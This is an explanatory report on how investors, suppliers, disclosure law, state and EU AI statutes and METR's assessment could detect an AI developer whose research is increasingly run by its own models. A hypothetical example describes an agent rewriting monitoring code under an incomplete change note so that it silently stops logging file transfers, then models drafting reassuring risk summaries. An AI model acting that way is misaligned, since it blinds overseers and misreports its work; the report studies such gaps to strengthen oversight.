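The century figure is unrealistic because Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September. Those commitments alone roughly equal a year of costs at the third-quarter rate, before Anthropic pays salaries or rents any extra computers. Spending will rise, so the third row is probably a better guide than the first. Revenue has also been rising, however. It was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

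These figures are rough, partly because accounting costs differ from cash. The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Managers could also economise, since they spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than the same capacity under long contracts. But suppliers who heard that investors had lost confidence might demand payment in advance, and the company could then fail with money still in the bank.

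Even so, if all investors refused to give Anthropic more money, it would probably take years to stop the company. If AI had doubled the pace of research, as in the earlier illustration, 3.4 years of research would produce nearly seven years of ordinary progress. The argument from funding was stronger before November 2026. Investors worried about the company's dependence on its own models could have denied it $117 billion by refusing to buy at the listing. Those who bought can't ask for their money back. They can sell their shares, but the buyer pays the seller, so Anthropic loses no money.

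### Customers, suppliers and lenders

The $248 billion would cover about 28% of Anthropic's commitments. Most of the rest will have to come from customers if investors don't provide it. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them more than $10 million.

Customers can react faster than investors, since a firm that distrusts Claude can often move its work to a rival's model. But customers see only the product, so a bank whose coding assistant works well can't see how Anthropic trained it or who decided what to train next. By the company's own measure, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and people seldom look for reasons to give up something they are buying more of. A scandal might drive customers away if they heard about it.

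Suppliers could act faster and more effectively. PitchBook (2026), an investor data firm, found that either side could end Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's savings would last much longer than that. Anthropic has also committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service, so Google too could turn off machines that the company needs.

Anthropic's suppliers have a financial reason not to stop its machines. Amazon owns 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, Google's share would be worth about $200 billion. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. A supplier that stopped the machines would damage its own investment, as Microsoft would at OpenAI, and would also lose a customer and perhaps a borrower.

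Suppliers' contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares don't. The contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries release a payment, and what happens if rent goes unpaid. Zinner cautions that there is no sign of a supplier using these rights to pressure Anthropic. Because the rights concern money and deliveries, suppliers would have no grounds to invoke them against an AI-run developer that kept to its contracts.

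The listing removed some of the conditions on Anthropic's funding. Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain terms. It paid $10 billion of that at once by buying shares, leaving $10 billion conditional. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and it paid the first $2.5 billion early. Anthropic thus received $12.5 billion without having to meet the original conditions.

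Lenders would matter more if Anthropic spent its cash and borrowed to meet its commitments. They can require regular accounts, restrict further borrowing and demand early repayment if the company breaks the loan terms. But they mainly want to know whether they will be repaid, and a developer with fast-growing revenue can reassure them of that whether humans or its own AI run its research.

### OpenAI's private investors

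OpenAI still relies on private capital. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. According to PitchBook, it filed confidentially for its own listing on 8 June, but it postponed the listing in September.

OpenAI's private funders can bargain in ways that buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares cannot, since those buyers get the same published documents as everybody else. An investor putting billions into a private company can negotiate for internal information, or for a right, like the one Microsoft held, to approve certain transactions. Such an investor could ask how far OpenAI relies on unreleased models and make the next payment depend on the answer. Because OpenAI has not yet raised money from the public, it may have to negotiate with private investors again sooner than Anthropic does.

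But the public would not learn their questions or the answers they received. OpenAI does not have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for it with any confidence. Large investors also do not necessarily favour restraint, as Microsoft showed in 2023. They can refuse money to a board that wants to slow down as well as to a reckless management.

### What Anthropic must disclose

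As a listed company, Anthropic must publish interim reports and annual reports with audited accounts, and promptly disclose certain events, such as a change of chief executive. Its senior executives and directors must report their trades in its shares. The company must also describe the *material* risks to its business, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors and the SEC can sue the company over false statements.

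Disclosure rules leave wide gaps. US securities law generally lets a company withhold even material information, unless a specific rule requires disclosure or the omission makes its other statements misleading. No standard form requires a company to report how often its models tried to evade their monitors, how much of its research they direct, or who reads their work. Auditors check the accounts but do not test the models. The SEC does not vouch for what a company writes, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

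The listing nevertheless produced an important disclosure about AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In an amendment to the prospectus on 2 November, Rijo reports, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, judging by internal estimates and expectations for future models. METR then published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

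Investors therefore learned of the change before Anthropic set its share price on 18 November. The law probably helped, because a company is especially exposed to claims over omissions when it is selling stock, and the 22 banks that underwrote the sale could face such claims too. That pressure is weaker in an ordinary quarter, when Anthropic might have disclosed the change several months later and in a vaguer sentence.

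It is less clear what investors could do with this information. They learned that AI was speeding up the research, which is no evidence about whether the AI had the right aims. Many would have welcomed the news. An investor looking for early signs that AI was taking over the company's research would find them presented as the company's strategy. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, the core of the business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it.

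Anthropic must also report to shareholders on its public purpose. Delaware requires this of public benefit corporations at least every two years, and Anthropic intends to publish a report annually. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the trust adds a commentary at the end. The experts Ortutay consulted thought Anthropic had wide leeway because it both defines and measures success. The trust's commentary is the most useful part of the format, because the trustees could use it to tell the public about a disagreement without dismissing anyone.

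If AI ran the company, models would probably calculate the research figures, draft the risk factors and answer the lawyers' queries about both. Executives could then sign a misleading filing in good faith. The threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to check the filing, but they would have no way to do so if every document they consulted came from the same systems. The accounts would be harder to falsify than the research figures, because banks and customers keep their own records of payments, while nobody outside the company has a comparable record of what happened in a training run.

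### What a fall in the share price could tell investors

A share price combines what buyers and sellers believe about a company's future profits. It can fall because interest rates rise, a rival releases a better model or computing costs more than expected. On 20 November Anthropic's shares fell back almost to $83, then closed at $88.91. Neither movement is evidence of a change in the company's safety.

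A growing danger might not lower the price at all. Suppose that investors put the chance of the company being shut down or ruined at $q$, and its value per share if it survives at $V$. Ignoring interest and any value left after a ruin, the price is

$$P = (1 - q)V.$$

Suppose that AI systems take over the research and raise $V$ by 20%, while $q$ goes from 1% to 15%. The new price is $0.85 \times 1.2 / 0.99 \approx 1.03$ times the old one, so the shares rise by 3% even though the chance of ruin has grown fifteenfold. The numbers are invented, but the same thing could happen at any developer with quickly rising revenue.

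That calculation also assumes that investors know about the danger and that it threatens Anthropic in particular. A catastrophe that ruined the whole economy would be even harder to see in the share price, because markets price risks reasonably well only when those risks leave some people better off than others. Someone who feared such a catastrophe would gain little by selling Anthropic shares and buying shares in a supermarket chain, because those would be worthless too.

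If the share price fell, the direct consequences would be mild. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million shares. At half the price it would need to issue 1.2 billion, which would dilute existing owners more but still leave the founders with 50.1% of the vote. A company that can do without new money for several years could also wait. Employees' own shares would lose value, and the best employees might leave. In a company where AI does most of the work, that would remove some of the remaining people who see what happens inside.

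A sharp fall in the share price is more informative when it affects one company and follows no financial news, especially if executives have been selling. It gives journalists and directors a reason to ask questions. Short sellers, who borrow and sell shares to profit if the price drops, have a stronger reason because they can make money by finding bad news first. They are among the few outsiders who would pay to investigate a company whose results looked excellent. But they would need evidence from outside its published accounts, and they would lose money every good quarter until they found it.

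## California's reporting law and the other rules on internal use

Securities law requires listed developers to disclose very little about their internal use of AI. Since January 2026, however, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to send a state agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI.

SB 53 grew out of a tougher proposal. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a dangerous model down completely. It would also have let the attorney general seek a court order against them. Newsom then commissioned a report from experts, and legislators based the narrower SB 53 on its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the approach "very light-touch" and listed what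 legislators had removed. They dropped independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made developers' assessments of internal use confidential.

### Which developers and models the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its duties on internal use apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify easily. Because the computing test applies from the start of training, a model counts even if it never leaves the company.

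The revenue test is odder. A laboratory that was funded by investors, used its best model only for its own research and sold almost nothing would not have to send California any summaries, even though all of its risk would come from internal use.

Every large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". It must say how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering by insiders and outsiders. It must also explain how the company handles the risks of internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Legislators were plainly thinking of something like a misaligned model inside the company that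 developed it.

The company must then obey its own framework, so a once voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. It can still change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the law doesn't define "extensively". The word could refer to hours of use, the number of teams involved or how far the company relies on the results. A model's use may spread from one team to ten without anyone ever deciding to use it extensively. The paper suggests two kinds of test as replacements. A regulator could look at what a system does, for example whether the company depends on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Or it could measure the computing power that a model consumes in use. The first test tracks danger better but relies on the developer's own description. The second could misjudge the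 danger, but a cloud supplier's bills, which the developer's AI doesn't keep, would help to verify it.

A developer's duties also depend on how the law defines "deploy". Before SB 53 became law, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts, and found that in most of them a court could read "deploy" to mean more than a public or commercial release. California ruled out that reading by defining the word as making a model available to a third party, and it covered internal use in separate clauses. As a result, a developer must publish a report on a model's risks only when it releases the model, while for internal use it must send the state a confidential summary.

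### The summary every three months

A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The developer can instead choose another "reasonable schedule" and communicate it in writing, without needing Cal OES to agree.

The statute sets no length, format or list of contents for a summary, and it doesn't require a named person to sign one. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the reporting portal, reprints the clause but adds no detail about what a summary should contain.

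Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send in, but the law doesn't require anyone to review the summaries. The law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. An official who wanted to warn the federal government about an alarming summary would have a duty to restrict access to it and no explicit permission to share it. From January 2027 Cal OES must publish an anonymised annual report, but it will cover only incidents, so the public may never learn how many summaries arrived.

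### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

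A critical safety incident is an event that has already happened, and four kinds qualify:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

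Most of the categories on the list cover only events in which someone is hurt. If a model broke into a stranger's computers without hurting anyone, as several did during tests in 2026, the incident might not qualify. In late amendments, legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm.

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

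### An example in which nobody is hurt

Suppose that in early January a large developer's agents start to choose which experiments to run next, because their earlier choices have been good. On 12 January one of them rewrites part of the software that monitors the other agents. It describes the change as "reduce duplicate alerts". The new code does that, but it also stops recording one type of file transfer between agents. An engineer approves the change that afternoon along with forty others.

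SB 53 does not require a company to report that AI is steering its research, because the law sets no limit on how much of that research AI may direct. If the company's framework counts this as extensive internal use, managers should have reviewed the risk assessments first, and skipping that review would be a breach.

The edit to the monitoring could be a deceptive incident, a category that doesn't require an injury. It happened outside a test and weakened the monitoring. But the agent's note was accurate though incomplete, so a lawyer would have to decide whether the omission was deceptive or just careless. The lawyer would also have to connect a missing log entry to a material risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and could honestly conclude that the company had nothing to report.

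If the agents in the example had permission to edit the monitoring, described every edit accurately and got a manager's approval each time, they would have deceived nobody. There would clearly be no incident, even if no person at the company still understood how the monitoring worked. This is the version to expect in Porter's scenario, where people hand over authority voluntarily.

The 15-day period starts when the company discovers the edit, but the agent changed the tool most likely to detect it. The next summary is due at the end of March, eleven weeks after the edit. The duty to send it rests on the company as a whole, so managers may assign the writing to anyone, including the agents. One model would probably draft the risk assessment and another would shorten it, before an employee checked the wording and uploaded the file. The summary might report that monitoring had improved and false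 alarms were down, and everyone involved could believe it.

An official at Cal OES could compare this summary with the previous one and with the company's published framework, and call the company with questions. But SB 53 gives the official no right to see the test results behind the summary, enter the offices, interview staff or read the monitoring code. The official also could not order the company to restore the old code or suspend the agents.

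### Fines without inspectors

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to send a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own framework. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so a hundred maximum penalties would equal about thirteen hours of revenue. The embarrassment of losing such a case could cost it more.

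A lawsuit would also let the attorney general demand documents from the company. SB 53 leaves officials with whatever powers other laws give them. A government order took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, but SB 53 doesn't let California issue such an order.

However, an attorney general needs some reason to sue, and may never find one if the only evidence is inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls this a circular problem in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Stronger powers don't necessarily solve this. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill enforces its demands by banning the model's release, which is no threat to a company that doesn't plan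 to release it.

The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives, and with medicine, where companies submit detailed trial plans before they test a drug on people. In both industries the regulator gets its information before a product is on sale.

### If the assessments are weak

SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that had assessed nothing could argue that it had nothing to summarise. It would break the law only if its framework had promised an assessment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

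The duty's force therefore depends on how the developer words its framework. One company might write that it periodically considers the risks of internal use, which is a promise that is almost impossible to break. Another might write that no model will receive permission to edit monitoring code until a separate team has tested whether the model conceals its edits. That promise is much more useful, and the company could break it on an identifiable day. Because the law penalises broken promises, a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer vague ones. Researchers and journalists can shame a company for a vague framework, but that pressure is probably weaker.

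Gradual change is another difficulty, because each developer decides when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a hypothetical system that is assessed in January and then changes daily throughout February, with no single change large enough to count. Suppose that a company reassesses a model only when a single update raises its score on an ability test by at least 10%, and that each weekly update raises it by 2%. After 13 weeks the score will have risen by about 29% ($1.02^{13} \approx 1.29$) without triggering a reassessment.

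Stix and colleagues recommended more specific measures, addressed to the companies themselves:

1. Test models for scheming before internal use begins, and have controls ready.
2. Set rules on which staff may use the most advanced models and for what, with several levels of access.
3. Create a team to monitor internal use and a board to supervise the decisions about it.
4. Before internal use, write a system card (a document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) and share it with selected staff and government agencies.
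5. Agree emergency plans with governments in case the other measures fail.

SB 53 requires none of these measures, though a company that put them in its framework would then have to carry them out. In the January example, the early system card would have helped most, because officials would have learned of the agents' ability to edit the monitoring before the agents used it. But the company would still have written the card, and the team and the board would be inside the company. Only the emergency plans are aimed at the last of the four steps, carrying out a decision to stop. Stix and colleagues thought governments might offer companies energy and better security in exchange for openness, which may be more realistic than expecting companies to be open voluntarily.

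### Employees as a source of evidence

Because California's officials cannot inspect the company, they depend heavily on people inside it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's reporting rules.

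These protections are stronger than the rest of the law. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors don't see complaints about themselves. OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2023, when they relied on one executive's screenshots.

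But the engineer who noticed the missing log entries in January might not be a covered employee. General California law still protects other staff when they report a violation, but they can't as safely report a danger that breaks no rule. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, so it doesn't protect the outside specialists whom developers hire to attack their models in tests.

An AI-run developer would have fewer covered employees each year. Its anonymous channel would probably run on computers that the company's agents maintain, so an employee who suspected those agents would do better to call the attorney general from home.

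### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it finishes investigating.

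Summaries are due every three months unless New York's new office, within the Department of Financial Services, agrees to another schedule. The office may pass the summaries to other agencies, and it can write rules that add reporting requirements, so it could specify what a summary must contain. The law also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This provision is less forceful than it looks, because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

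The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it may not cover an unreleased model that stays in California. The amended text also lacks the section on whistleblowers that was in the version the legislature passed in 2025.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires developers to undergo independent audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. These auditors will have a legal right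 to access, which METR had to negotiate with Anthropic.

In the January example, an auditor could ask for the history of changes to the monitoring code and an explanation of each one. This is the first duty in any of the three state laws that gives an outsider direct access to the evidence. But the auditor comes only once a year, and checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. It must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions, and state officials receive the same redacted version. An auditor who relied on the developer's agents to find the relevant files would also lose much of the benefit of direct access.

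JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the Illinois law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that private citizens cannot sue to enforce the safety rules in any of the three laws. It also describes the delay until 2028 as time to train auditors, who will need expertise that few people have.

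The European Union's AI Act covers internal use less directly. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* concludes that this probably covers a developer's internal systems in the EU. The exemption for scientific research is narrow, and speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify, but nobody has tested these boundaries. Developers who sign the Act's accompanying code of practice must manage serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release it. They must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market, so for a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures.

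The EU's sanctions are much larger. Under Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the market, and can fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. But the power to withdraw a model from the market probably would not stop a company from using it internally.

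The White House Accord, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could therefore start work a year before Illinois requires them, but how useful they are will depend on what the companies let them see.

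| Rule | Reporting on internal use | Incident reports | Outside verification | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Confidential summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | 15 days | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but the state must agree to another schedule | 72 hours | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
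| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York | 72 hours | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General procedures; a detailed report only for models on the market | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Regulators can request documents | Fines up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
| White House Accord | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | No legal deadline | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

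### Trade secrets and the burden on firms

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In their joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, they called reports every three months unnecessary. They warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the reports from Cal OES, and that the law "could unintentionally make us less safe" if that happened. They also objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before facing a penalty. They added that all the facts about an incident may not be known within 15 days.

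The security concern deserves the most weight. A file explaining how a model got past its developer's monitoring would be as useful to another misaligned model as to a hacker. The more detail the state demands, the more dangerous its archive becomes, so keeping the summaries short serves security as well as industry. Illinois addresses this by having an auditor read the documents on the company's premises, where the auditor can see far more than a state agency could safely store.

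The complaint about cost is weaker. The duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, penalties depend on the severity of the violation, and a developer that learns more after its first incident report can amend it. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did. That is also a reason to doubt that the bill changed their behaviour very much. A 60-day period for corrections would suit an honest company with a clerical problem, but it would also give an AI-run developer two more months.

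### Why a weak duty may still matter

Defenders of the law can reply that a developer can be held to what it says in even a thin report. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as official filings. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that without such a law, competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

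A dated, written statement also makes a whistleblower's job easier. The engineer who found the missing log entries only has to show that the company told the state its monitoring was complete when it wasn't, which an attorney general with no AI expertise can understand. Without the statement, the engineer would have to make a hard technical argument that the missing entries were dangerous. The reporting duty therefore helps officials judge a problem as well as learn of it, provided that somebody inside the company notices the discrepancy and speaks up.

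The ban has an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Executives at an AI-run developer would usually meet the first condition, since they would believe their models' reports. They might fail the second, because a court could decide that it is unreasonable to pass a model's assessment of itself to the state without checking it. If courts took that view, companies would need some independent check on their models to keep this defence, and the exception would do more good than the fine.

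Fines can deter the people who sign off a misaligned model's reports, but they can't be expected to deter the model, which would have no reason to care about the company's money except as a means to its own ends. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems as a possible remedy, but this would not cover an executive whom the models had deceived. It would be more useful to make a named person certify that they had checked each summary against records the models could not edit, but SB 53 does not require this.

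## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

California's officials receive summaries of risk without the evidence behind them. In autumn 2026 METR examined that kind of evidence inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its answer on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### What the evaluators saw

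METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models), and METR used most of them to analyse the data.

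*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models itself and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most employees, because a graph of public launches leaves out any model that staff are already using to build the next one.

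### How the index works

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

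The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index because no single benchmark stays useful for long. A test that defeated the models of 2024 may be too easy for those of 2026, so nobody can plot both years on it. The index combines many tests by estimating an ability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark. It assumes that model $m$ will score about

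$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

on benchmark $b$, where $a_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. Researchers can use the result to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

The formula also shows why strong models are hard to measure. If $a_b = 1$, a model scores 88% when its ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty by 2, 95% when the gap is 3, and 98% when the gap is 4. Going from 3 to 4 raises the score less than half as much as going from 2 to 3, so a few badly worded questions could hide the improvement. Bot Mutiny lists this among METR's warnings, since Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks.

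### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Solving the hardest tasks is a large improvement if they are far harder than the rest but a small one if they are only slightly harder, and it may be impossible to tell which is true from the scores alone.

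Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the figure was lower either because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of this was missing from the headlines. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but didn't mention that the claim was restricted to well-specified tasks.

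It also matters whether the pace of progress changed or the models jumped once. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a more capable class of model. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that someone with only the public models could plausibly see a single step at Mythos and no other change. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.9, but they continue along the steeper line, which makes a single step hard to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and still needed a slope 1.63 times the old one afterwards. Outsiders could not have ruled out a single jump without the inside data.

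### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If that guess is right, a pace of twice the old rate would have been only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

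The interviews suggest how AI might have accelerated Anthropic's work. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

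The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The simplest reading, for nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress sped up by about the same amount. If AI assistance were a second, separate cause, one might expect the industry to be moving at four times its original pace by now, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

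Some independent evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's account is compatible with part of the objection, because it already allows for other causes in late 2025. The remaining disagreement is about the months since then, for which METR relied partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. Readers therefore cannot tell whether METR has an answer to nostalgebraist.

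### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. At the top of its assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A later table lists the subjects of the redacted material, which include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

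Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that could help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The company's reason is a good one, since rivals would want this information and anyone worried about the pace of AI should not want every laboratory to learn how to go faster. But the same reason applies to nearly all evidence about who directs a company's research, because that evidence also shows how the company does its research. An AI-run developer could therefore give this reason truthfully and remove what outsiders most needed to read.

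The public had seen more of the important evidence when METR had weaker rights or less access. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it marked. For a short review in October, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. With deeper access, METR got closer to the secrets Anthropic most wanted to keep, and more of what it learned could not be published.

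One remedy, suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper and endorsed by Mowshowitz, is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then check METR's conclusions against the full evidence, including what the public can't read, without giving it to competitors.

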